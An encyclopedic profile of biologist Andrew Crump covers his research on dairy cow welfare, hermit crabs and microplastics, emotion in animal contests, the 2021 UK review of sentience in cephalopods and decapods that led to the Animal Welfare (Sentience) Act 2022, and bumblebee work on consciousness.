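# Andrew Crump: from animal welfare science to research on sentience

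## Doctoral work on animal emotion and welfare in Belfast

Andrew Crump is a British biologist who studies animal welfare and sentience, especially in invertebrates. He earned a first-class degree in Biological Sciences from the University of Oxford in 2016 and a doctorate from Queen's University Belfast in 2020. Also in 2020, he became a postdoctoral researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), on a project led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. In 2021 he co-wrote the review that led the UK government to include octopuses, crabs and their relatives in its animal sentience law. He has lectured in animal cognition and welfare at the Royal Veterinary College since 2023. The college lists macaques, dogs, cattle, chickens, hermit crabs and bees among the animals he has worked with.

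### Measuring a mood that nobody can report

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, pleasure or fear. According to LSE's *Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT)*, researchers still argue heatedly over whether fish, octopuses, bees and crabs have it. Few biologists doubt that cows do, but it is harder to tell how a cow feels at a given moment, and much of Crump's early research dealt with questions of that kind.

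Welfare scientists call an emotion or mood an affective state. They describe it by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how intense it is). Panic and boredom are both unpleasant, but only panic is intense. Animals cannot report their affective states, so researchers infer how an animal is faring from welfare indicators, which are measurable signs such as behaviour or body temperature. In *Affect-Driven Attention Biases as Animal Welfare Indicators*, Crump, Arnott and Bethell (2018) explained the limitations of the usual indicators. Behaviour is hard to interpret and differs between species and between individuals, and some of it, such as the repetitive movements of captive animals, can become unrelated to mood. Physiological measures change with exercise and the time of day, and they often reflect arousal when researchers want to measure valence.

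Human psychology suggests another way to study emotion in animals, because mood changes how people think. Unhappy people are more likely to hear bad news in an ambiguous sentence. The Animal Welfare Research Network's *MEASURING EMOTIONS IN ANIMALS* gives the example "the doctor measured little Emily's growth", which could refer to her height or a tumour. Psychologists call a tendency to interpret ambiguous signals as good or bad news a judgement bias. In 2004, Harding and colleagues adapted the idea to rats, training them to press a lever at one tone to get food and to leave it alone at another tone to avoid a burst of white noise. At a tone in between, rats from stressful housing pressed less often, as if they expected the noise. Mood can also affect attention bias, a tendency to attend more to some kinds of stimuli, such as threats.

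Crump worked on both biases at Queen's. His supervisors, according to the Royal Veterinary College's *Dr Andrew Crump*, were Gareth Arnott, who studies how animals fight, and Emily Bethell of Liverpool John Moores University, who in 2012 had run the first experiment on mood and attention bias in animals. The college describes his thesis as work on animal behaviour and welfare, while LSE says more specifically that it explored how human activity affects animal cognition and emotion. The papers Crump wrote with the two supervisors fit LSE's description well, since they deal with cows kept in sheds and crabs exposed to plastic.

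### Attention as a welfare indicator

Judgement bias tests require long training, and some animals never learn the task. Stressed animals may be the most likely to fail, which would skew the sample. Animals tested repeatedly learn that the ambiguous signal brings no reward and stop responding to it. Attention tests often need little or no training, so Crump and colleagues searched for every study that had compared animals in different moods and measured their attention to something emotional. They found 12 studies on eight species, and all but one reported a difference that mood could explain.

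The simplest of these tests records where an animal looks. Bethell showed rhesus macaques two photographs of monkey faces, one aggressive and one neutral, after a veterinary check or during a period of extra enrichment. With sheep and cattle, researchers opened a hatch for ten seconds to reveal a dog, then closed it and timed how long the animal kept watching the hatch. Animals watched for longer when given drugs that cause anxiety and for less time when given drugs that relieve it.

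Other tests infer attention from reaction times. The emotional Stroop task measures how much an upsetting word or picture delays the subject's response to a colour. In the dot-probe task, two pictures appear and vanish, and a dot replaces one of them. A quick response to the dot suggests that the subject was already looking at that spot. In spatial cueing, an emotional cue appears on one side of a screen, followed by a neutral target on the same side or the opposite one. This lets researchers separate the speed of noticing the cue from the difficulty of shifting attention away from it. As of 2018, nobody had published a dot-probe or emotional cueing experiment that compared animals in different moods.

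It is hard to infer mood from attention. Bethell and colleagues had predicted that stressed macaques would look longer at the aggressive face, but they looked away sooner. Anxious people also fix on threats in some studies and avoid them in others, so a short look could mean calm or fear. A slow response in the Stroop task may come from hesitation in moving the hand and have little to do with attention. Chimpanzees did slow down when they had to touch a frame around a photograph of the vet, but only seven of 16 had learned the task, after 900 to 6,700 trials, so this version saves little time. Arousal is also hard to separate from valence. When people search for a face in a crowd, they tend to find the more arousing expression faster, whether it is angry or happy.

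Attention also depends on specific needs and fears. Hungry people notice food, and insomniacs have trouble looking away from anything to do with sleep. A sheep that stares at the place where a dog stood is afraid of something in particular, and you can learn little from that about whether its life is going well. Crump and colleagues concluded that attention tests might be better for finding out what an animal fears or wants than for scoring its general mood. Later work on sheep is consistent with this. *Attention Bias Test Measures Negative But Not Positive Affect in Sheep*, a 2020 replication study, reached the result in its title by using drugs to produce anxious, calm and happy states.

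### Twenty-nine cows and five buckets

The team chose a judgement bias test for dairy cows. Farmers in Europe and North America increasingly keep cows indoors all year. Cows given the choice usually prefer pasture, particularly at night, and will push weighted doors as hard to reach it as they will for fresh food. It was much less clear how pasture affects their mood. Crump, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Optimism and pasture access in dairy cows*, using 29 Holstein–Friesians at a research institute in Hillsborough, County Down, in the summer of 2018.

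In training, a cow entered a pen with a single bucket 11 metres from the start line. The bucket held 130 grams of concentrate, a feed that cattle love, when it was on one side of the pen (the left for some cows, the right for others), and was empty when it was on the other. After 18 days, all 29 cows had learned the difference. They typically reached a bucket on the food side in 5.75 seconds, but typically had not reached one on the empty side when the trial ended after 20 seconds. By the end of training, the team was also leaving the food-side bucket empty in a third of its trials. The cows walked to it just as fast when it was empty, so they were not relying on the smell of the food. Sometimes finding this bucket empty also made the cows slower to give up on the empty test buckets later.

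The team then split the herd into two groups. For 18 days, one group grazed from 4 pm to 10 am while the other stayed in cubicle housing around the clock. The groups then swapped for another 18 days. This crossover design compared each cow with herself, so a cow's boldness or greed would affect the results for both treatments equally. Every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, while both groups were indoors, each cow did six trials. Five used the familiar places, and one used an empty bucket at one of three places in between. Crump moved the cows and Kirsty Jenkins set the buckets. Helen Kabboush then timed the approaches on video without knowing which cows had pasture or which side held the food.

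A cow in a good mood should expect food in an in-between bucket, and so approach it more often and faster. The cows did treat these buckets as ambiguous, approaching more readily the nearer a bucket was to the food side. But access to pasture made no difference to how they judged these buckets. It changed only how fast they approached the bucket they knew to be rewarding, and not in the predicted direction. Cows took 6.38 seconds to reach it when they had pasture and 6.28 seconds when they lived indoors.

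A tenth of a second over 11 metres is a tiny effect, even with a p-value below 0.001. The published average times across all five buckets, 7.12 and 6.42 seconds, differ by seven times as much, which is odd because the analysis found no difference at the other four buckets.

Crump and colleagues interpreted the slower walk as a sign of better welfare. They drew on a 2001 hypothesis by Spruijt and colleagues that animals with few rewards in their lives value each one more. If so, a cow that had spent the night on grass would walk more slowly towards a bucket of concentrate than a cow with nothing else to look forward to. Some evidence from calves supports this, as they responded faster to a signal of reward when they lived in basic housing than in enriched housing. However, animals under severe chronic stress lose interest in rewards and also slow down, so the interpretation depends on separate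 evidence that the cows at pasture were comfortable.

Another possible explanation is that the cows with pasture access were less hungry. Cattle at pasture start grazing at dawn, around six, whereas the cows indoors got fresh silage only at nine, an hour before testing began. Crump and colleagues answered that hunger should then matter most early in the session, but time of day had no effect. Neither did body condition, a score of how well fed a cow looks. The time-of-day result is some evidence against the hunger explanation. Body condition is weaker evidence, since it reflects weeks of feeding and is a poor guide to what a cow ate that morning. Cows with pasture also approached a bucket in 47.75 per cent of trials, against 53.24 per cent when they lived indoors, and this drop did not vary reliably between the five bucket locations. A full stomach would explain a slight drop in approaches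 to buckets in general at least as well as a rewarding life would.

A bigger worry is that the team came up with the explanation after seeing the result. They had expected pasture to speed the cows up, and would have called that optimism. If faster and slower responses both count as evidence for pasture, the test cannot produce evidence against it. To their credit, Crump and colleagues proposed a rule that later researchers could follow: a difference only at the ambiguous buckets suggests judgement bias, and a difference around the known reward suggests anticipation. They also noted that the two effects act in opposite directions and might cancel out.

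Responses to the ambiguous buckets may not have differed between housing types because pasture does not improve a cow's mood, or because any improvement fades once she comes indoors. Alternatively, the task may have been too insensitive to detect a difference. A meta-analysis of 71 judgement bias studies had linked smaller effects to female subjects, to tests based on location and to tests where the bad outcome is just an empty bucket, and all three applied here. The experiment also produced little data on the ambiguous buckets, the most important part of the test. With one ambiguous bucket per session, it had at most 464 such trials, or about 77 for each ambiguous position under each type of housing.

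Not much of this reached the farming press. Agriland's *New NI research project demonstrates effects of housing cows on cow optimism* opened with the claim that total confinement may harm the "optimism" of cows, then reported that the study had found no difference in judgement bias, its only measure of optimism. The scientific paper's title probably contributed to the confusion. MRCVSonline's *Cows' wellbeing may be impacted without access to outside pasture* kept to emotional wellbeing, which is closer to what the team concluded. Farmers Weekly's *Dairy cows at pasture have more rewarding lives, study shows* was accurate, and quoted Crump saying that there was no difference at the middle buckets. Crump told Agriland he hoped the research would encourage farmers, retailers and government to see that pasture access "should be protected".

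The better evidence for that view comes from sensors on the same cows' hind legs. Crump, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Pasture Access Affects Behavioral Indicators of Wellbeing in Dairy Cows*, found that cows with pasture lay down for 9.89 hours a night, about 22 minutes longer than the 9.52 hours indoors. They also walked more, and lay down fewer times a day (11.65 against 12.31) but for longer at a stretch. More of the herd lay down at the same time, which suggests that cows were not competing for a comfortable spot. These differences are modest as well, and the results for lying bouts depended partly on which housing a group had first, but the team had predicted the direction of the differences. *Welfare of dairy cows*, a scientific opinion of 2023, cites the study as part of its evidence that cows walk more when they have pasture.

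A third measure, eye temperature, was inconclusive. Some researchers think that chronic stress warms the surface of the eye, so Crump, Jenkins and colleagues (2022), in *Pasture access and eye temperature in dairy cows*, photographed the cows' right eyes with a thermal camera after the bucket sessions. The cows with pasture had warmer eyes in the first 18 days but cooler eyes in the second 18. The first period included hotter weather, with a maximum of 30°C, and the pasture had no shade, so the readings may have reflected the sun's heat rather than stress.

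### Hermit crabs and plastic

People may affect an animal's mind through pollution as well as housing. A hermit crab protects its soft abdomen with an empty snail shell, and a shell of the wrong size reduces its growth and number of offspring and sometimes leads to its death. To change shells, the crab has to find a new one, compare it with the old one and choose between them. *Microplastics disrupt hermit crab shell selection* (Crump, Mullens and colleagues, 2020) used this process as a test of cognition.

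The crabs came from a beach in Northern Ireland and spent five days in tanks of seawater and seaweed, some of which also contained 4-millimetre polyethylene spheres. The team then removed each crab from its shell and gave it one that was half its preferred weight. Two hours later, they put the crab in a dish, 10 centimetres from a shell of the ideal weight, and gave it 30 minutes to move in. The final sample was 64 females, 35 from tanks without plastic and 29 from tanks with it.

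| | Clean tanks (35 crabs) | Plastic tanks (29 crabs) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the better shell | 25 (71%) | 10 (34%) |
| Moved into it | 21 (60%) | 9 (31%) |
| Median time to touch it | 948 seconds | 1,800 seconds (the limit) |

Crump and colleagues concluded that microplastics impair the gathering and processing of information, but the table shows a deficit only in reaching the better shell. Of the crabs that touched it, 21 of 25 from clean tanks moved in, as did nine of ten from the plastic tanks. Once a crab had reached the shell, plastic seems to have made no difference to its choice, though ten crabs are very few to go on. Crump and colleagues mention that plastic might dull the crab's ability to assess a shell from a distance. They also mention that swallowed plastic can make crustaceans feel full, so that they eat less and have less energy to move. That could keep crabs from reaching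 the shell without impairing how they gather or process information.

The dose is also in doubt. The team described its concentration of 25 particles per litre as more realistic than that of most laboratory studies, since the highest count recorded in nature was 100. But it reports putting 50 grams of spheres, each weighing 0.02 grams, into 10 litres of water, which makes 250 per litre. One of those figures must be wrong, and if it is the 25, the claim to realism fails.

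Charlotte Mullens ran the trials, while Crump helped to design the study, analysed the data with others and wrote the manuscript. The 2020 paper mentions that UK law did not regulate research on crustaceans. *Animal contests and microplastics*, a 2021 follow-up that Crump co-authored, was about fights over shells. In 2023, Crump, Aiken and colleagues returned to shell choice in *Short-Term Microplastic Exposure Impairs Cognition in Hermit Crabs*.

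### Winning, losing and mood

Arnott studied fights between animals. Biologists usually explain these contests by two assessments an animal makes, one of how valuable the prize is and one of how well it can fight, either in absolute terms or relative to its rival. In *Emotion in animal contests*, Crump, Bethell and colleagues (2020) proposed that these assessments work by producing emotions. They defined an emotion as a short-term state that arises in response to things an animal will work to get or avoid, and a mood as the running average of such emotions. Valence then gives the animal a common scale for comparing a meal with an injury. For instance, hungry goldfish put up with more electric shocks to feed than well-fed ones do.

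Animals that win a fight tend to start and win more of them, and losers tend to back off. The standard explanation is that a defeat carries information about the animal's own strength. Crump and colleagues suggested that it also lowers the animal's mood, which makes it pessimistic about the next fight. The two accounts are hard to tell apart from this pattern alone, but they make different predictions when events unrelated to fighting are involved. If mood is responsible, a scare from a predator should make an animal less willing to fight, and a lost fight should make it jumpier about rustling leaves, even when being jumpy doesn't help it.

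In the Animal Welfare Research Network's press text, *Emotion in animal contests*, Crump said, "We have found that animals' emotions also influence unrelated cognition and behaviour." But the paper is a review with no experiment of its own, and its abstract presents this effect as a prediction. Arnott's group later tested part of the idea. In QUADRAT's *The secret life of animals*, a 2023 interview, Arnott described pigs that learn which corner of the pen has the full bucket and then, after a fight, encounter a bucket between the corners. A pig that has just lost should be less inclined to check it.

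Crump and colleagues deliberately left conscious feeling out of their definition because nobody can measure it directly in an animal. Oddly, their scheme counts anger as a positive emotion, since an angry animal approaches its target, even though anger feels bad to people. An animal could also have emotions in their sense and feel nothing at all. Birch's project at LSE had set out to study whether animals do feel anything.

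Crump had joined that project by the time the paper appeared. The Royal Veterinary College says his full-time LSE post began in 2020, and the contests paper lists addresses for him at both LSE and Queen's. But the Animal Welfare Research Network in December 2020, and Agriland and Farmers Weekly in March 2021, called him a postdoctoral researcher at Queen's. Neither LSE nor the college mentions such a job in its biography of him. He still gave Queen's as an address in 2023, when he already worked at the college, so the most likely explanation is that he kept his Queen's affiliation for the Belfast papers and the press mistook it for his job. He may instead have held a short appointment at Queen's alongside the LSE post.

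## The 2021 government review of sentience in octopuses, crabs and lobsters

In 2020, Crump joined Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT), a project which the European Research Council funded for five years. According to LSE, Birch and his team wanted to know how to study sentience scientifically and how the science could improve laws, policies and the care of animals. They planned to treat sentience as an evolved trait that varies along several dimensions, and to link those dimensions to measurable features of behaviour and the nervous system.

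In March 2020 the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) advertised a contract on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2020). Defra wanted a review of the evidence for sentience in cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish, shrimp and prawns), and of how commercial practices affect their welfare. LSE's in-house consultancy helped Birch put together the winning bid, and Defra awarded the contract that June.

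Defra had legal reasons to commission the review. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 protects only vertebrates, but ministers can extend it if scientific evidence satisfies them that other animals can feel pain or suffer. The government had also promised a new law on animal sentience after leaving the European Union, and had to decide which animals to include. It introduced the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill in the 2021–22 parliamentary session, when the review was already under way. The first version of the bill covered only vertebrates but included a power to add invertebrates later.

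Birch wrote the review with Charlotte Burn, an animal welfare scientist at the Royal Veterinary College; Alexandra Schnell, a comparative psychologist at Cambridge who studies the minds of cephalopods and crows; Heather Browning, a philosopher who has also worked as a zookeeper; and Crump, the team's expert on animal behaviour. They drew on more than 300 studies and published their findings in November 2021 as *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021). Crump is listed last on the report but first on the academic paper that followed, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022). The first author has usually done most of the work on a paper, though this one takes its method and decapod evidence from the joint report.

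### Why pulling away is not enough

Most animals recoil from harm, but that doesn't show that they feel pain. In a 2023 article for LSE, Crump explained why with the example of touching a hot stove. Nerve signals travel from your hand to your spinal cord, then back to the arm muscles, which pull the hand away. Signals also travel from the spinal cord to the brain, where you feel the burn, but by then your hand is already moving. The withdrawal results from nociception, the detection and processing of harmful stimuli, and would happen without any pain. A crab may therefore jerk its leg away from something hot without feeling anything.

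People can also make the opposite mistake. Crump notes that into the 1980s, many surgeons regarded babies' screaming and writhing as reflexes and rarely gave them anaesthetics.

In other mammals, scientists can look for the brain structures linked to feeling in humans. This works badly for invertebrates, whose ancestors split from ours over 500 million years ago and whose brains have a different layout. A different layout doesn't rule out sentience, just as crustaceans can see with eyes built very differently from ours. Birch and colleagues therefore combined evidence about the nervous system with evidence of behaviour that is hard to explain as a reflex.

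The review team started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991, and found them both too narrow and too lax. The criteria required opioid receptors, although an invertebrate might dampen pain with other chemicals. They also accepted any response that worked like a human's response to pain, which would include a reflex such as pulling a hand off a hot stove. Even a lasting change in behaviour could count, though jellyfish show such changes without a central nervous system.

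### The eight criteria

The first four of the new criteria concern the nervous system and the last four concern behaviour.

1. **Nociception.** The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for harmful stimuli.
2. **Sensory integration.** Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. **Integrated nociception.** Nerves connect the nociceptors to those parts of the brain.
4. **Analgesia.** The animal's own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers and anti-anxiety medicines, change its response to harm as they would if they were easing pain or distress.
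5. **Motivational trade-offs.** The animal weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain compares them on a common scale.
6. **Flexible self-protection.** It tends, guards or rubs the place where it was hurt, in ways that go beyond a fixed reflex.
7. **Associative learning.** It learns to connect harm with something neutral, such as a place, or learns a new way to avoid harm. Getting used to a stimulus does not count, and neither does becoming jumpier.
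8. **Analgesia preference.** When injured, it learns to take a painkiller or anaesthetic, prefers a place where it can get one, or puts getting one ahead of other needs such as food.

None of these proves sentience. Nociceptors alone are very weak evidence, but a preference for analgesia is persuasive by itself. In a 2021 experiment by Robyn Crook, octopuses that were injected with acid in a chamber they had liked then avoided it. They came to prefer another chamber, where they had access to a local anaesthetic, and recordings showed that the anaesthetic silenced the nerve signals from the wound.

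For each group of animals and each criterion, the reviewers stated how confident they were that the animals met it. "Very high" confidence means that the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. "High" means that the evidence convinced them despite some room for doubt, and "medium" that they had concerns about its reliability. "Low" means that there is little evidence either way, while "very low" and "no" confidence are for evidence that is seriously inadequate or missing. An animal with low scores may simply be one that nobody has studied. The reviewers then counted the criteria that reached high or very high confidence:

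| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Protect the animals; more research is not urgent |
| 5–6 | Strong | Treat them as sentient in welfare law |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Protection may be reasonable, for example if close relatives have stronger evidence |
| 2 | Some | Do not rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Unknown, or unlikely if good studies show the other criteria to be absent | Depends on which of the two applies |

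Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria. The reviewers found nothing to justify more than medium confidence that jellyfish or sea anemones meet any of them. The reviewers chose not to give the criteria numerical weights, which they thought would be arbitrary. But a simple count also weights the criteria, because it treats having nociceptors as equal to preferring painkillers. The reviewers answer that the scale is a rule of thumb, and that anyone using it should look at which criteria an animal meets as well as how many.

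### How true crabs reached five

Among the decapods, the evidence of sentience was strongest for true crabs, a group that includes shore crabs and edible crabs but not hermit crabs. Crump and colleagues had high or very high confidence that true crabs meet criteria 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7.

The evidence for nociceptors is indirect, because no experiment has conclusively found one in any decapod. Nerves in crayfish antennae fired more in water at 60°C than in saline, but the experimenters did not try milder heat, so these nerves may be ordinary temperature sensors. The high rating depends more on genetics and ancestry. Blue crabs and three other decapods express relatives of TRPA1, a protein that detects harmful stimuli in animals from flatworms to humans. Insects and nematode worms, which are related to decapods, also have nociceptors.

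The evidence for sensory integration is stronger. True crabs have large hemiellipsoid bodies, which are brain structures involved in learning and memory. In one experiment, crabs gradually stopped fleeing from a repeated visual threat. When the background changed, both the crabs and their hemiellipsoid bodies reacted again. Nobody has traced nerves from nociceptors to these structures, so criterion 3 got a low rating.

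The very high rating for analgesia looks generous. Héctor Maldonado's group found that morphine weakened a crab's defensive response to electric shocks, more so at higher doses, and that an opioid blocker cancelled the effect. But when Barr and Elwood gave morphine to shore crabs in 2011, the animals went limp, so the drug may make crabs sluggish rather than relieve pain. In other experiments, serotonin injections made crabs react more strongly to a danger signal, and fluoxetine, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, removed another species' preference for the dark.

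In the best experiment of this kind, Fossat and colleagues (2014) stressed crayfish with electric fields, and the crayfish then avoided the lit arms of a maze. Serotonin had the same effect on unstressed crayfish, and an anti-anxiety drug made the stressed ones willing to enter the light again. This is good evidence about crayfish, but the work on true crabs seems to leave room for reasonable doubt. A rating of "high" would be easier to defend and would not change the overall grade. A rating of "medium" would leave true crabs with four criteria, and their evidence would drop from strong to substantial.

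Five studies provide evidence of flexible self-protection. Shore crabs with acid on one eye kept that eye withdrawn for longer than the other. Edible crabs that had lost a claw touched the wound more often if a person had pulled the claw off than if the crab had shed it. Crabs with formalin injected into one claw rubbed it with the other. Crump and colleagues concede that no single study is fully convincing, but the studies involve different injuries and their results are consistent.

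The main evidence for learning is a 1992 experiment by Maldonado's group. Some crabs received shocks in a lit chamber, while others received identical shocks in a dark one. A day later, the first group took longer to enter the light. Stress or tiredness cannot explain this, because both groups had the same shocks. In a 2016 experiment, Magee and Elwood trained shore crabs with two shelters, one of which delivered shocks, and then let them choose. Only 36 of 66 picked the safe shelter first, which is close to chance. Crump and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too hard, but they consider the kind of learning it tested the most likely to indicate sentience.

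The evidence on trade-offs comes mostly from hermit crabs. Appel and Elwood reported in 2009 that it took 17.7 volts on average to drive them out of a shell they liked, and 15.0 volts for a poorer one. The p-value was 0.0465 on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Crump and colleagues point out that a standard two-sided test gives 0.093, which most scientists would not call significant. A second study, at a constant 8 volts, found that the crabs were less likely to abandon the better shells. Hermit crabs also stayed in their shells when the water smelled of a predator, but a strong smell of mussels had the same effect. Hermit crabs got a medium rating. No study had tested criterion 8 in any decapod.

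By the reviewers' own rule, the main groups come out as follows:

| Group | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 (all but trade-offs) | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 (1, 2, 4, 6, 7) | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 (1, 2, 3, 7) | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | 3 (1, 2, 6) | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 (1, 2, 4) | Substantial |
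| Spiny lobsters | 2 (1, 2) | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 (1, 2) | Some |
| Nautiluses | 1 (1) | Unknown |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 (1) | Unknown |

In their conclusions, the report and the paper both describe the evidence of sentience in caridean shrimps as "substantial", although these shrimps meet only two criteria. Their medium ratings on two more might justify an exception, but neither conclusion gives that reason.

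The middle grades also depend on very little evidence. Every decapod group passes criterion 1 by inference, and all but the penaeid shrimps also pass criterion 2. Groups that pass both need only one more pass for "substantial". Hermit crabs got that extra pass for grooming their abdomens after shocks, which 31 of 61 animals did in one study and only one animal did in each of two others.

### Protecting 15,000 species on the evidence of a few

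There are about 15,000 species of decapod and 750 of cephalopod, and scientists have tested very few of them for signs of sentience. Birch and colleagues still recommended protecting every species in both groups. Their main argument is consistency with the law on mammals, which covers species that nobody has tested, even though much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. The strength of the evidence for an invertebrate species depends partly on whether it lives well in a tank and whether it is found near a laboratory. A law that protected crabs but not lobsters would turn these gaps in research into lasting gaps in protection. It would also confuse people who don't know how zoologists divide decapods into infraorders.

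The comparison with rats makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. All mammals have a neocortex with the same six layers, which is a good reason to generalise from one species to another. Decapod brains vary much more. Crabs seem to combine information mainly in the hemiellipsoid bodies, and lobsters in a different structure, the accessory lobe. Even among true crabs, the morphine results from one species did not replicate in another. Fish are a fairer comparison. They have no neocortex, and some scientists doubt that they feel pain, but UK welfare law covers all of them. If that is acceptable, it is hard to object to covering all decapods too.

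The reviewers also found no group that clearly failed a criterion. Crump and colleagues later acknowledged that negative results are hard to publish, which makes this finding weaker support for sentience.

Penaeid shrimps, which include commercially farmed species, are the hardest case. The reviewers admitted that there was very little evidence about them and included them mainly because a law that covered only some shrimps would cause confusion. That is a sensible legal reason, but it isn't evidence that the shrimps feel anything. Limiting the crustaceans covered to decapods was also partly a matter of convenience. A 2017 study of an amphipod, a crustacean that is not a decapod, found results like those of the crayfish experiments, so the recommendation leaves out an animal for which there is more direct evidence than for some it includes.

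The reviewers also argued that it is wrong to wait for certainty when animals may be suffering badly. The UK had already followed this precautionary principle in 1993, when it gave the common octopus legal protection in research although its advisers said the science was inconclusive.

### What the government did

Birch and colleagues advised the government to count all cephalopods and decapods as animals under both the 2006 Act and any future sentience law. They also called for bans on declawing crabs before returning them to the sea, on selling live decapods to untrained people, and on boiling decapods alive without stunning where a more humane method is available. They considered high-welfare octopus farming impossible.

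The government announced on 19 November 2021 that it would extend the Bill to both groups, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). In a written answer reproduced on the parliamentary tracking website Parallel Parliament, the government cited the review and called the evidence "clear", a stronger word than the reviewers used for most decapods. In the same answer, it said it had no plans to add other invertebrates. Crump and colleagues say their evidence led directly to the amendment, though they also mention a coordinated campaign by dozens of animal advocacy organisations.

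The Bill became law on 28 April 2022. The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines an animal as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod or decapod, and lets ministers add more invertebrates by regulation. It creates an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. According to FAOLEX, a United Nations database of legislation, the Secretary of State must lay a response before Parliament within three months.

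That duty to respond is the main thing the Act requires of ministers. Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, notes that the committee may examine policies but does not have to, and that the Act never defines "due regard". The Conversation's *Lobsters and octopuses have feelings, says new animal welfare bill* adds that ministers can ignore the committee's recommendations. Crump's summary that lawmakers must pay "due regard" to these animals' welfare therefore makes the law sound stronger than it is, though he also stresses that the law does almost nothing to stop a person from hurting a crab.

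### Critics of the criteria

*Animal Sentience*, the journal that published the decapod paper, also publishes responses from other researchers. Crump and his four co-authors published their reply to these responses, *Animal sentience research*, in December 2022 (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022).

Butlin, a philosopher, argued that a sceptic could accept that an animal meets the criteria and still suspend judgement about its sentience. The criteria describe abilities that go with feeling in humans, but other animals might have the same abilities without feeling anything. He wanted evidence that an animal performs differently when it feels a stimulus than when it merely registers it. One test would use trace conditioning, which is learning to connect two events separated in time. Some studies suggest that people can do this only when they are aware of the events. If an animal normally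 learns the connection but fails when the experimenter masks the signal or distracts the animal, its learning may depend on awareness too.

Crump and colleagues agreed that this would be compelling evidence. But researchers have only just begun to run such experiments on invertebrates, and a government that needs to decide now can't use a criterion that almost nobody has tested. They said their framework is for grading existing evidence to inform legislation, not an agenda for future research. They also argued that one ability might well evolve without sentience, but that this becomes less likely the more of the abilities an animal has. They had found no evidence that people can unconsciously weigh injury against reward or tend a wound flexibly.

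This is a reasonable defence of using the criteria in policy, but it doesn't refute the sceptic. Failing to find unconscious trade-offs in people does not show that such trade-offs are impossible, just as a lack of studies on shrimps does not show that shrimps feel nothing. The argument from accumulation is also strongest when the criteria are independent, and Crump and colleagues accept that they are not fully independent. True crabs meet only two of the four behavioural criteria, so little evidence has accumulated for them.

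Gibbons and Chittka, who have worked with Crump on bees, warned that the criteria could produce both false positives and false negatives. They thought looser criteria could suit precautionary policy and stricter ones could suit formal scientific evidence of pain. They also recommended narrowing the list to pain alone, so that it wouldn't miss evidence that matters for animals undergoing procedures that injure them. Other commentators complained that the list was already too focused on pain. Crump and colleagues defended that focus, arguing that pain has a special place in welfare law and that scientists have studied it more than any other feeling.

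Crump and colleagues did propose a stricter version of criterion 7. It would exclude the simplest form of conditioning, in which a single signal overlaps in time with the harm, because people can probably learn that unconsciously. They said the change would not materially affect their assessment of decapods, citing strong evidence that decapods can learn from the consequences of their actions. For true crabs this is debatable. In the 1992 experiment, the lit chamber and the shock occurred together, so a critic could argue that the result shows only the kind of learning the new wording excludes. Without criterion 7, true crabs would pass four criteria, and the evidence for their sentience would be only "substantial". Crump and colleagues rejected even stricter versions because there are too few studies to apply them.

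Irvine, another philosopher, applied the grading rule to the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. She found that it meets three criteria, enough for the rule to class its evidence as "substantial", but she thinks it is unlikely to be sentient because it fails others. Crump and colleagues replied that the rule is only a default and that failing other criteria is a good reason to depart from it. But under the rule, failures affect the grade only in the lowest band, so a worm that fails several criteria can get the same grade as a lobster that hasn't been tested on them.

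## Bumblebee experiments and the evidence for pain in insects

Crump and colleagues graded other people's experiments for the government review, but at ASENT he also worked on new experiments. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an official summary of the project up to the end of 2022, Crump led a sub-project on bumblebees with researchers at Queen Mary University of London. His main partners were Lars Chittka, who runs a laboratory there on how bees sense and learn, and Matilda Gibbons, a doctoral student in that laboratory who was looking for signs of pain in insects.

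### The facilitation hypothesis

The sub-project was meant to apply an idea from *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020). Scientists disagree about what consciousness is and which parts of the brain produce it, so a test based on one theory will convince only people who accept that theory. Birch suggested starting from a more modest assumption, the facilitation hypothesis, which is that perceiving a stimulus consciously "facilitates, relative to unconscious perception, a cluster of cognitive abilities" that involve the stimulus. Conscious perception here means perception that feels like something to the animal. Conscious and unconscious perception are compared with everything else kept the same, including the stimulus and the difficulty of the task.

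Birch took three candidates for the cluster from experiments on people. The first is trace conditioning, the learning across a time gap that Butlin wanted to use as a test. People distracted by another task can still learn to connect a tone with a puff of air in the eye when the two overlap, but not when the puff comes a second later. The second is rapid reversal learning, or noticing that a rule has been reversed. In one study, arrows predicted where a target would appear. When the experimenters reversed the rule, people who had consciously seen the arrows adapted within 100 trials, but people who had perceived them only unconsciously did not. The third is cross-modal learning, such as connecting a smell with a sound. The evidence for it is inconclusive because another team reported that people can learn such connections unconsciously.

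A bee that could do all three might still do them without feeling anything. Birch therefore wanted experimenters to block conscious perception and see which abilities the animal lost. In people, they can do this by masking, for example by showing a picture very briefly and then covering it with another image. Bees can't report whether they saw the picture, as people can, so Birch proposed looking at the pattern of losses. If a mask prevents learning across a time gap, reversal learning and cross-modal learning in bees but leaves simpler learning intact, this is evidence both that the three abilities depend on conscious perception and that the mask blocks it. The hypothesis also predicts that species with one of the abilities will tend to have the others.

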